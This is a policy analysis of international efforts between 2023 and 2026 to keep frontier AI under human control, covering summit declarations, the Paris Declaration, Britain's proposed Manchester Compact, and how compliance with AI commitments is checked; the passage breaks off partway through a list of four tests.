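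## The campaign for human control of frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

In September 2026, 21 governments called for stronger oversight of frontier AI. They were part of a campaign to keep people in control of the most capable AI systems, and that campaign had begun in 2023 with both the United States and China taking part. Its supporters have produced several declarations, but they disagree about whether the next one needs both countries from the start.

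### The summits from Bletchley to Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park. Computer Weekly reported that 28 governments and the EU signed its declaration. According to the UK government, they agreed that frontier AI could bring substantial risks through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control". BusinessLIVE's *US, China and scores of governments sign AI safety Bletchley declaration* (2023) describes the presence of a Chinese vice-minister as a first for Western efforts on AI safety. The vice-minister said China was willing to contribute to "an international mechanism with global participation".

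| Summit | Date | Who signed the main text | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | November 2023 | 28 governments and the EU, including the United States and China | Risks from frontier AI |
| Seoul | May 2024 | Ten governments and the EU, including the United States | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Paris | February 2025 | About 60 governments and organisations, including China and India | Public benefit, jobs, energy use and access |
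| Delhi | February 2026 | More than 80 governments, including the United States and China | Development, skills and access |

The agenda grew with each summit. In Seoul, governments still gave safety a good deal of attention. The UK government announced that they had agreed to link their testing institutes and share information about models' capabilities and risks, and 16 companies made separate safety commitments. The organisers called the Delhi meeting the AI Impact Summit, and safety was by then one topic among many.

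The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris text. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. To get both signatures, the organisers would have had to weaken the text for the United States and make it more demanding for Britain.

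RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* suggested that a narrower focus on security risks might be more practical, and that other states could help build consensus between the major powers. Britain has since tried to play roughly that role.

The United States signed again in Delhi, where the declaration was built on voluntary initiatives, although its delegate, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". China had declined to sign in Seoul, so Bletchley and Delhi are the only summits where both countries signed, and those texts required almost nothing of them. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence of what they would accept in a more demanding agreement.

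### A deadline without a host

In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, issued the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. A red line is something that no developer or user of AI may do under any circumstances. The signatories asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

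The campaign didn't settle which acts the agreement should prohibit. This probably made it easier to collect signatures from people who worry about different dangers, such as engineered pandemics and mass unemployment. But it left the hardest negotiation to governments, none of which had agreed to host it.

Fifteen months can be enough time to negotiate a treaty. The landmine campaign needed only 14 months after Axworthy's invitation, but it had a host government and an early draft. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have no agreement on red lines for AI and no draft of one, though some have adopted parts of the idea in weaker forms.

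### The Carolina Principles

The G20 was the first forum to produce a text in autumn 2026, and that text points away from international oversight. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that, on the eve of a ministerial meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, a White House official said Washington would press the other members not to create new oversight bodies for AI.

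The ministers adopted the G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* on 2 September. The principles call on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", but allow for "engagement in international discussions". Under the principles, governments should apply existing sector-specific laws where they can, limit any new rules to gaps in those laws, and consider what people lose when regulation delays a useful technology, while international cooperation should be voluntary. The principles do not mention AI by name and contain nothing on dangerous capabilities or loss of control.

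TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that all members, including China and Russia, backed the principles, and calls this a diplomatic win for the Trump administration. It also says the principles favour rules on demonstrated harms over rules on hypothetical risks. The published text doesn't draw that distinction, and drawing it would have ruled out most precautions against loss of control. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents the ministers' consensus as the start of an American answer to China's World AI Cooperation Organization, although China joined the consensus.

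Britain inherits the sovereignty sentence, so any government that dislikes a British proposal in 2027 can point out that the G20 has already asked members to make their own policies. Britain can reply with the clause about international discussions, or with the ministers' statement from the same meeting, which encourages members to "advance measurement science for AI" (G20, 2026). That gives Britain a fairly good opening to propose common test methods, but a poor one to propose a supervisory body.

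The American position may also be less settled than the text suggests. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reports that the administration wanted the world to follow its lead on AI policy while it was divided at home. An organiser approaching Washington would do well to find out which officials are worried about frontier AI before sending a proposal.

### How Norway and Finland gathered their signatories

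Less than three weeks after Chapel Hill, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a text that takes the opposite approach. The Wall Street Journal article *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) describes how Støre recruited by text message. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." Around that time, Carney was also discussing AI regulation with President Macron of France and had proposed his own "technology stability" body.

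This was an allies-first approach, and it moved quickly. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) was published on 21 September with 22 signatories. They included the president of the European Commission and both the president and prime minister of Finland, so the list covered 20 countries and the Commission. The next day, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Either another government had joined by then or the higher figure counts Finland twice. The call remains open to other leaders.

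The signatories declare that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, and make three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluations.
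3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The signatories are more varied than a group of Western allies. They include Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, and the request about access to expertise gives poorer countries a reason to sign. But the demands are easier to endorse than they look, because the signatories mostly ask others to act. The leaders asked companies for mandatory tests, which only a government can impose, and did not promise to legislate. The wording "explore creating" an institution also commits nobody to create one.

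The capability thresholds in the Call are a milder version of red lines. When a model crosses one, governments meet, but the developer has not broken a prohibition as it would have by crossing a red line. The meeting could still be useful if governments decided beforehand what they could do there, such as ask for a pause while evaluators examine the model.

Støre told the Journal that he heard the American president saying that "the only thing that matters" was beating China, which helps explain why Støre didn't begin with Washington. If he was right, asking the United States would have delayed the text without improving its chances.

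### Competing offers in late September

Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were missing from the Call. Britain's absence was the most surprising, since its prime minister, Andy Burnham, was in New York that week to promote a global AI agreement. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham described Britain as a possible "honest broker" because of its relations with the EU, the United States and China. He was about to meet Trump for the first time as prime minister and planned to assure him that Britain would take a measured approach. Trump has acknowledged some risks from AI but called warnings that it threatens humanity's existence a "HOAX".

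Burnham may have avoided the Call because a mediator loses some credibility by signing one side's demands. His government was also undecided. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

The companies soon had an alternative to the Call. On 29 September, six days after the Security Council's meeting on AI, executives of the largest AI companies had lunch at the White House and signed a "morally binding" commitment, which Trump also signed. Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the commitment recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and names no public authority that could receive reports or impose sanctions. Görgen concludes that self-regulation has become American state policy.

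The White House text conflicts directly with the Call's request for independent evaluators. It also makes it harder for the campaign to recruit companies, because a company can now say it has already made a safety commitment with the government whose goodwill it needs most.

### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November, governments and companies signed a joint text in Paris. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

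The signatories say they are building on efforts that include the Call for Control and the Security Council meeting. They make three main commitments. They will develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and put test protocols and tools in a shared public repository. They accept responsibility according to their role, under safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. They will also share information about serious incidents and early warning signs.

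Some of the details go well beyond the Call. Developers promise to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This matters because loss of control could begin before a model is on sale. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. The developers also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", which removes a model's safeguards by altering its weights, though the text does not require anyone to stop publishing weights.

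Other passages give companies a lot of discretion. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing arrangements. The signatories promise to comply strictly with standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which commits them to much less in a country with no mandatory standards. An American developer could keep that promise fairly easily at home, because the United States has only a voluntary framework.

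### The Manchester Compact

Burnham gave his own plan a name and some content on 30 November, when he told a parliamentary committee that AI may be close to improving itself with little or no human involvement. He wants G20 members to agree on what he calls a Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office sets out four "guardrails" for it:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
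2. Governments and the public know about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain plans to pursue new international standards through the G20, which the United States chairs until Britain takes over for 2027. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of the standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and asked companies to let it help evaluate their models.

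On 4 December, Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026) ("'Coalition of the willing' on AI"), a Greek article based on Politico's reporting, said the plan would have to reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies. It added that internal disagreements and tight deadlines made consensus very difficult.

The G20's consensus rule is the main weakness of this route, but a determined chair can get around it in some ways. When G20 ministers couldn't agree on wording about the war in Ukraine in 2022 and 2023, the chair issued a summary under its own name. In November 2025, South Africa got leaders to adopt a declaration at a summit that the United States boycotted. Within days, Trump excluded South Africa from the Miami summit, although he gave other reasons. Britain could also invite willing governments to sign the Compact at a separate event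 during its presidency. This would avoid a veto, but the Compact would lack the authority of a G20 decision.

### How the demands changed

Between September and the end of November, the campaign's demands became weaker in some places and more specific in others.

| Subject | Call for Control, September | Paris Declaration, November | Manchester Compact, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before deployment, with independent evaluators | A common framework; developers support independent evaluation where appropriate | Independent experts can check how developers manage risks |
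| Incidents | Shared reporting of serious incidents | Common categories and timely sharing; early warning systems | Developers report quickly |
| Stopping a model | General demand for human control | Developers keep the means to shut models down, including in training | People can step in when AI goes wrong |
| New institution | Explore one that sets standards and enables verification | Explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help | None among the guardrails |
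| Countries with little expertise | Access to expertise and trusted evaluation in all regions | Test methods and results more accessible across regions | Britain offers its institute's help |
| Who would act | Mostly companies and UN members | The signatories themselves | G20 members and developers |

The proposed institution has almost disappeared. In September, leaders wanted to explore a body that could verify compliance. By November, governments and companies would explore only a mechanism for exchanging information. The four guardrails include no institution, which is understandable because they were proposed for a forum whose current chair opposes new institutions.

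The campaign has not simply retreated, because the leaders who signed the Call mostly told others what to do, while the companies in Paris accepted duties of their own. Firms usually bargain harder over words that apply to them. The loss of "mandatory" is more serious. If companies support evaluation only where they consider it appropriate, those with the riskiest models can refuse it, and those are the models evaluators most need to see.

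### Who is in the coalition

Going by Finland's list for the Call, 24 countries and the European Commission have signed at least one of the two autumn texts.

| Signed | Governments |
|---|---|
| Both | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Only the Call for Control | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and the European Commission |
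| Only the Paris Declaration | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom |

Only five of the Call's 20 countries signed in Paris. The other 15 may not have changed their minds, since some may not have been asked and others may have objected to signing alongside companies. But no single text has the support of all 24 countries on the two lists, so an organiser can't assume that they form one coalition.

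France, Japan and Britain were three of the six AI powers that had not signed the Call, so their signatures in Paris were a gain. The United States, China, India and South Korea have signed neither text. South Korea hosted the second summit and ranks third for notable models. Germany signed the Call but not the Paris Declaration, though the German company Black Forest Labs did sign the Declaration.

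The campaign has also replaced much of its original support since Bletchley. Only 13 of the 28 countries that signed there have signed either autumn text, and the largest losses are the United States and China. The other 11 members of the present group, including Norway and Finland, are new.

The list of companies covers frontier AI better than the list of governments. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the world's leading developers, signed a text that their own government did not. Google did not sign in Paris, although it endorsed the ten British-backed principles in early December. Meta, SpaceXAI and all the leading Chinese developers are also missing from the Paris list. Several signatories make specialised products, such as Synthesia's videos of artificial presenters, and add little to the list's coverage of dangerous capabilities.

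Of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, 75 percent is in the United States and 15 percent is in China, so all other countries together could directly regulate only a tenth. They would have to influence the rest through sales, contracts and companies' promises.

### Whether a core is growing

The campaign has the beginnings of a core group. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts within seven weeks. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). As chair, it will meet regularly with Denmark, Estonia, Iceland and Latvia, which signed only the Call, and with Sweden and Lithuania, which signed neither text.

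The core gives outsiders no reason to join. The Call and the Paris Declaration offer no payments or members-only benefits and set no penalties for staying out. A government that signs neither can still read the published evaluations and use the shared repository, and it avoids annoying the US government.

Britain's AI Security Institute could provide a benefit reserved for coalition members. Its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026 showed that the model could exploit weaknesses in computer security. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quotes Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, saying that many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute's work. A government that cannot test frontier models itself would value early access to such results, or help applying them to its own hospitals and banks.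 But withholding an urgent warning from outsiders would leave their networks exposed, and attackers could then use those networks against members. It would be safer to share warnings with everyone and reserve training, joint evaluations and technical help for members.

Reputational pressure might partly help instead, but the 24 countries are far short of the third of all states that Finnemore and Sikkink think a norm usually needs before it spreads quickly. The campaign also has no draft treaty, and its only date for an agreement comes from the Red Lines call.

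The group therefore appears to have a committed core and a changing set of other members, but it does not yet appear to be growing by its own momentum. A better test than the next list of names would be whether governments that signed the Call put its first request into their own laws or public contracts. Germany, Spain and Denmark could do this partly by enforcing the EU's AI Act, while Canada and Australia would need their own measures.

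### Washington and Beijing first, or the middle powers

The campaign's supporters disagree about what to do next. One view is that a text on loss of control has little value until the two leading AI powers accept it. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails but needs the support of the United States and China. This follows from the minimum rule, since one careless developer could undo everyone else's caution.

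The other view is that middle powers should organise themselves now. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), published less than two months earlier, argues that these countries increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do it. In April, Kendall had named France, Germany and Canada as partners.

At the G7 summit in June, Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a third arrangement, a coalition led by the United States, and Canada supported the idea (The Next Web, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). The coalition would include most frontier developers, but probably not China. It would also depend on an administration that has been willing to act unilaterally against AI companies, according to The Next Web.

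A rough calculation shows how the choice between a strict text and a mild one depends on the chance of agreement. Suppose that risk is proportional to computing power, and that a strict text removes half the risk from any developer it covers, while a mild one removes a tenth. These figures are assumed, but the shares of computing power are real. Countries other than the United States and China have 10 percent of the computing power, so a strict text that covers all of them removes 5 percent of the total risk. A mild text that covers every country removes 10 percent. If the strict text is certain to be agreed, the mild one is the better choice when its own chance of agreement is more than 50 percent.

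If the strict text also set conditions of sale, and these changed the conduct of developers with half of America's computing power, it would cover 47.5 percent of the total and remove almost 24 percent of the risk. That is more than twice what the mild text could achieve even if agreement were certain. The case for starting with middle powers therefore depends heavily on whether their markets and contracts can change what American companies do inside their laboratories. Even this wouldn't be enough for catastrophes that follow the minimum rule, because developers with the other half of America's computing power, and all Chinese developers, would remain uncovered.

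Statements by the United States and China suggest that the United States objects mostly to international authority and China mostly to exclusion. The United States still signed the Delhi declaration and agreed to an incident channel with China, so it will accept talks and some voluntary undertakings. China spoke of "global participation" at Bletchley, is open to UN oversight according to The Irish Times, and warned against closed circles after the San Francisco signing.

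This creates a problem for the plan to invite the two powers later. China criticises arrangements made by clubs of American allies, so it might refuse a finished text from one even if it found the contents acceptable. Inviting Chinese experts to comment on drafts would require little of the middle powers and would weaken the objection. Consulting the United States early, however, would give officials who oppose international rules time to press its allies to withdraw. Australia, Japan, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain would feel that pressure most, because each has signed both one of the campaign's texts and the American-led San Francisco Declaration.

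Both approaches may make little progress without a crisis, and Chatham House has recommended preparing for one. A text drafted by middle powers could be useful then, even if the United States and China ignore it at first, because governments in a crisis tend to use drafts that already exist.

### Dividing the Compact

Britain doesn't have to choose one approach for all four guardrails, since they would meet different amounts of resistance.

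| Guardrail | What makes agreement easier | Likely obstacle | Where to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can step in | The two powers have already affirmed human control of nuclear weapons | Agreeing on what counts as control | G20 |
| Openness and fast reports | Their incident channel needs similar definitions | Companies and governments fear embarrassment | G20 for definitions, middle powers for duties |
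| Independent checks | Existing work by the testing network | The White House text leaves audits to company boards; China may not admit foreign evaluators | Middle powers and willing companies |
| Keeping AI from bad actors | Every government fears criminals and terrorists | Rules on open-weight models | G20 |

The first and last guardrails are broad enough for the G20 to accept, but members could probably sign and ignore a sentence on human control as easily as the Bletchley declaration. Britain could make the sentence more useful by asking each member to name an authority that can order a developer to stop a model. A government could name one under its own laws, so it would be hard to reject the request on grounds of sovereignty.

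The middle powers have more reason to go first on independent checks than on other measures. The nine governments in Paris could agree on what access an evaluator needs, then require evaluations with that access for their own public contracts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have already accepted the principle, and all three want government customers. If evaluators examined a company's internal safeguards as well as the product on sale, they would also assess some of the risks that arise before release.

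If the Compact is divided, leaders may celebrate the easier half and drop the stricter one. Britain could reduce this risk by publishing both halves together and opening the stricter one for signature the same day, to show which governments accepted independent checks and which accepted only the general principle. Burnham could then no longer be an entirely neutral broker, because Britain would be asking others to sign a text it had already joined.

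The leaders' meeting in Miami will be an early sign of how much room he has to act. If the leaders repeat the ministers' sentence about national sovereignty, a British proposal for common duties will start at a disadvantage. If they also keep the clause on international discussions, or welcome the AI Security Institute's work on standards, Britain can begin its presidency with test methods and incident definitions and leave the argument about new institutions for later in the year.

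## Checking whether members keep their commitments

A text that leaders adopt in Miami, or under Britain's presidency, will change little by itself. Someone has to turn it into duties, collect reports on what each member has done, check those reports and respond when a member breaks a commitment. A coalition can fail at any of these steps while its members keep meeting and issuing statements.

### From signature to response

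| Step | How it fails | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|
| Turn words into duties | Nobody decides which ministry or company must do what, or by when | New statements that repeat the old promise |
| Collect reports | Members report late, or describe procedures instead of results | Gaps, or long reports that nobody can compare |
| Check the reports | Members judge themselves, or choose what the checker sees | Almost everyone seems to comply |
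| Respond to a breach | The other members have no penalty they are willing to use | Silence, or a quiet change to the promise |

An early failure can hide later ones. For example, a developer that turned an evaluator away could cite the discretion the Paris Declaration allows. Nobody would record a breach, so the signatories would appear to have kept all their commitments.

The OECD publishes companies' answers under the Hiroshima Process without verifying them, so the process stops after the second step. The Financial Action Task Force completes all four steps, since it sends assessors and the countries it lists lose money. No international agreement on frontier AI completes all four yet.

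### What the G7 and G20 scores measure

Volunteers at the University of Toronto have checked every year since 1996 whether G7 governments keep their promises, and a sister group does the same for the G20. They choose some of the commitments that leaders made at a summit, then search public sources for what each member did about them before the next summit. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or acting against the commitment. *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) converts an average score S into a percentage with the formula P = 50 × (S + 1). A group whose members had all started work but finished none would score 50 percent.

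The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) assessed members' promises, including one to keep investing in programmes that help small companies adopt AI. On that promise, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the EU scored +1, while Japan and the United States scored 0. The average was 0.75, or 88 percent.

The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) did the same for the previous year's summit. Scott's *G7 France* gives long-run averages for the G7, and Kirton's *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (2026) gives them for the G20.

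| Summits | What the analysts scored | Average, all subjects | Digital and AI commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7, 2024 | 20 of 469 commitments | 92% | 94% for AI at work |
| G7, 2025 | 20 of 148 commitments | 80% | 88% for each of two on adopting AI |
| G7, long run | 22 digital commitments | 78% | 74% |
| G20, 2024 | 13 of 174 commitments | 70% | 79% for transparency of digital platforms |
| G20, since 2008 | 447 assessments, 19 of them digital | 71% | 75% |

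On these figures, governments keep most of their promises about AI. But the figures cover only promises that were made, and none of the three AI promises from 2024 and 2025 was about dangerous models. They concerned small companies, the use of AI in energy systems, and equal opportunities at work. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, point out that leaders at Kananaskis hardly discussed how to govern the leading models.

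The sample is also small. The shares Scott gives imply that G7 leaders made roughly 28 commitments on AI in 2024 and 47 in 2025, so the analysts scored about one in 25. Wu and Kaur say their group favours commitments that members can measurably carry out, at least in part, within a year. A duty that needs new legislation could easily take longer, and would then score 0 at best or be left out of the sample.

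Vague promises may be easier to keep. G7 members scored 100 percent for keeping a promise to "promote" investment in quantum technology, but only 31 percent for keeping a promise to develop a roadmap for the trade in critical minerals. The roadmap was a specific product, so anyone could check whether it existed. One comparison proves little, but organisers should be wary of treating a high score as evidence of a strong agreement.

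The method also doesn't show whether the summit made any difference. A government that had already planned to subsidise AI for small companies gets the same +1 as one that did so because of the promise. The analysts rely on public sources, so they could not check most promises about frontier AI, for which the evidence is held inside companies or intelligence agencies.

The scores are more useful for following one member over time. In December 2024, the United States scored 95 percent on the 20 commitments from that year's G7 summit. By May 2025, after President Trump had taken office, its score on the same commitments had fallen to 75 percent, while every other member's had held steady or improved. The United States ended with only partial scores on women's health and clean energy abroad, but full scores on cyber security and AI at work, which suggests that a promise can survive a change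 of government if the new leaders also want it. On the G20's 2024 commitments, which President Biden's government had accepted two months before it left office, the United States came last with 27 percent.

Kirton also lists factors that tend to accompany higher compliance. For climate commitments, they include short deadlines, meetings of the responsible ministers and a link to an international organisation that works on the subject. These are correlations, and governments may simply set short deadlines for things they already intend to do. But the measures take little effort, and Britain could use all three for incident reporting in 2027 by setting a short deadline, giving the follow-up to the G20's digital ministers and asking the OECD to collect the results.

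### What companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 are easier to check, because they required a specific document by a set time. The UK government announced that sixteen companies had signed them at the Seoul summit, and four joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the companies had to release details of their thresholds before the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

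In *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, listed twelve companies with published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Of the other eight signatories, six had published nothing, and IBM and Samsung had published documents that covered only part of what they promised. In November 2025, nine months after the deadline, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) still counted eight of the twenty signatories as having failed to publish, including all three Chinese companies.

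Two of the missing companies, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu (now called Z.ai), matter particularly because they release capable models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to June 2026, found that they had still not published a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed, had not published one either. The two signatures therefore made no difference to what outsiders could learn about how these four companies manage severe risks.

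A published framework may also commit a company to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who would decide.

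Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores are partly to be expected when a young industry is measured against much older ones. But they calculated that a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from omitting measures that at least one competitor already includes in its framework. The study covers only what companies wrote, so a company might be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests.

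The most important part of the Seoul text was the promise to stop. According to the Future of Life Institute, by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached a dangerous threshold. Some had made pausing conditional on what their competitors do. The institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, but Stelling and colleagues had also found that some commitments weakened between versions without a clear explanation.

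Such conditions are a reasonable response to the fear of less careful rivals. But because each company wrote its own thresholds, it can revise them when a model gets close to one, and still truthfully say that it is following its framework. Governments could make this harder by requiring companies to publish each change and the reason for it, and to apply the old threshold to any model already in training.

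Some companies let outsiders check whether they keep their commitments. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with unpublished information about how the companies used them. This is a much better check than reading the companies' frameworks, but it requires their permission, and a company that expected bad results could refuse next time.

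In Seoul, 27 governments and the EU also promised to agree on shared thresholds for severe risks, in a statement that Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* said "lacked specificity". They still have not agreed on red lines, so the companies' own thresholds are the only ones most developers have to consider.

### The Global Partnership on AI

A promise also needs an organisation that can follow it up. Canada and France started the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 with 13 other members. It had experts, a secretariat and the support of the United States, but in 2024 it merged with the OECD's work on AI. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) attributes its troubles to its structure, funding and purpose.

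The partnership's secretariat was at the OECD in Paris, but two separate centres, in Montreal and Paris, ran the expert groups that did the substantive work. Other members felt that Canada and France were in control, and had little reason to think of the partnership as theirs. They also had trouble paying for it, because governments find it very hard to give money to another government's centre. The founders had attracted members by telling them that contributions would be small or voluntary. Staff kept leaving because the budget was uncertain.

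The disagreement about purpose was probably worse. Many experts joined to recommend policies, but the United States and some large European governments insisted that only governments would make policy and wanted the experts to produce practical tools. The experts became frustrated and produced little that others could use, while the OECD's own experts worked on a definition of AI and a way to track incidents.

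The partnership still looked healthy from outside because its membership grew from 15 to 29 in four years. Brookings calls this growth the partnership's most demonstrable success.

Brookings advises anyone planning a new body to use an existing one where possible, give it a precise mandate with milestones, and secure at least $5 million to $7 million a year for five years. That is $25 million to $35 million, much less than the cost of training one leading model. The merger gave the partnership steadier funding and a direct route into the OECD's policy work. Brookings predicted that this would solve the partnership's problems, but did so only two months after the merger was announced.

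### The Council of Europe's convention

A treaty should be easier to enforce than a promise, but only once enough governments have ratified it. Ratification usually requires parliament's agreement, while a signature only shows that a government intends to join. The Council of Europe opened its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature on 5 September 2024. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a Dutch government record, lists 21 signatories, including Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only the EU has ratified the convention, which it did on 15 May 2026.

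The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, according to the reference article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU has ratified it but is not a member of the Council, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from members. If all four arrived by the end of December 2026, it would take effect by 1 April 2027.

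Enough signatories could ratify, since 15 of them are Council of Europe members. But after 27 months the AI convention has only one of the five ratifications it needs, whereas the landmine treaty needed 40 and took effect 15 months after its signing ceremony. The delay doesn't prove bad faith, because parliaments are slow and the EU took 20 months to ratify. Still, a government gets most of the publicity when it signs, and it faces no penalty if it then delays ratification. The United States signed under the Biden administration, and a White House that rejects global governance of AI is unlikely to ask the Senate to approve the convention.

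The convention lets each party decide how to deal with the private sector. The EU, the only party that has ratified it, had little to change, since it declared that it would carry out its duties concerning companies through its existing AI Act. Norway has said that it will apply the convention's principles to companies directly, while Ukraine promised only "other appropriate measures". Anyone checking compliance would therefore have to judge Norway and Ukraine by different standards.

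The convention has an advantage over the Global Partnership on AI because it provides for monitoring. The Council of Europe requires non-members that join the convention to help pay for that monitoring.

### Whether soft law leads to binding rules

Supporters of soft law see it as a way for companies and governments to try out a rule without risking fines, so that lawmakers can then adopt what works. The Seoul frameworks partly followed this path. The EU's code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires them to send such a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one, with fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework.

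Legislators have also imposed duties on the companies. California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Both require a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Critics think that voluntary promises let companies and governments avoid legislation. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but said that formal regulation would have to back them up. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. They did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights, although stolen weights could do far more damage than unmarked content. The commitment that AI executives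 signed at the White House in September 2026 is the clearest case of a promise replacing a law.

The timing suggests that soft law influences what a law contains more than whether there is one. The EU had almost finished the AI Act before the companies met in Seoul, so their promises can't explain its decision to legislate, but their frameworks helped to fill in the details. In Washington, where the government doesn't want binding rules, the same companies' promises have not produced any. The answer to the dispute therefore depends on what a particular government would have done without the voluntary text, which can save years of work for a government willing to legislate but may give an excuse to one looking for a reason not to.

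Turning a voluntary framework into law can also weaken it. A company that risks a fine for breaking its own framework has a reason to write "may consider" instead of "will". Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would violate the California law. Legislators can reduce this problem by setting the minimum content themselves, as California and New York did for incident reports.

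### Four tests for a new coalition

Anyone judging a new agreement, whether the Manchester Compact or a treaty, can start with four questions.

1. **Does the text name an actor, an act and a date?** One of Burnham's guardrails is that developers report incidents quickly. A version that passes this test would be: "From 1 July 2027, every developer of a frontier model reports serious incidents to its home government within 72 hours."
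2. **Who checks?** The checker should have access to the evidence and should not depend on the member's permission or money. If members assess themselves, their reports are only claims.
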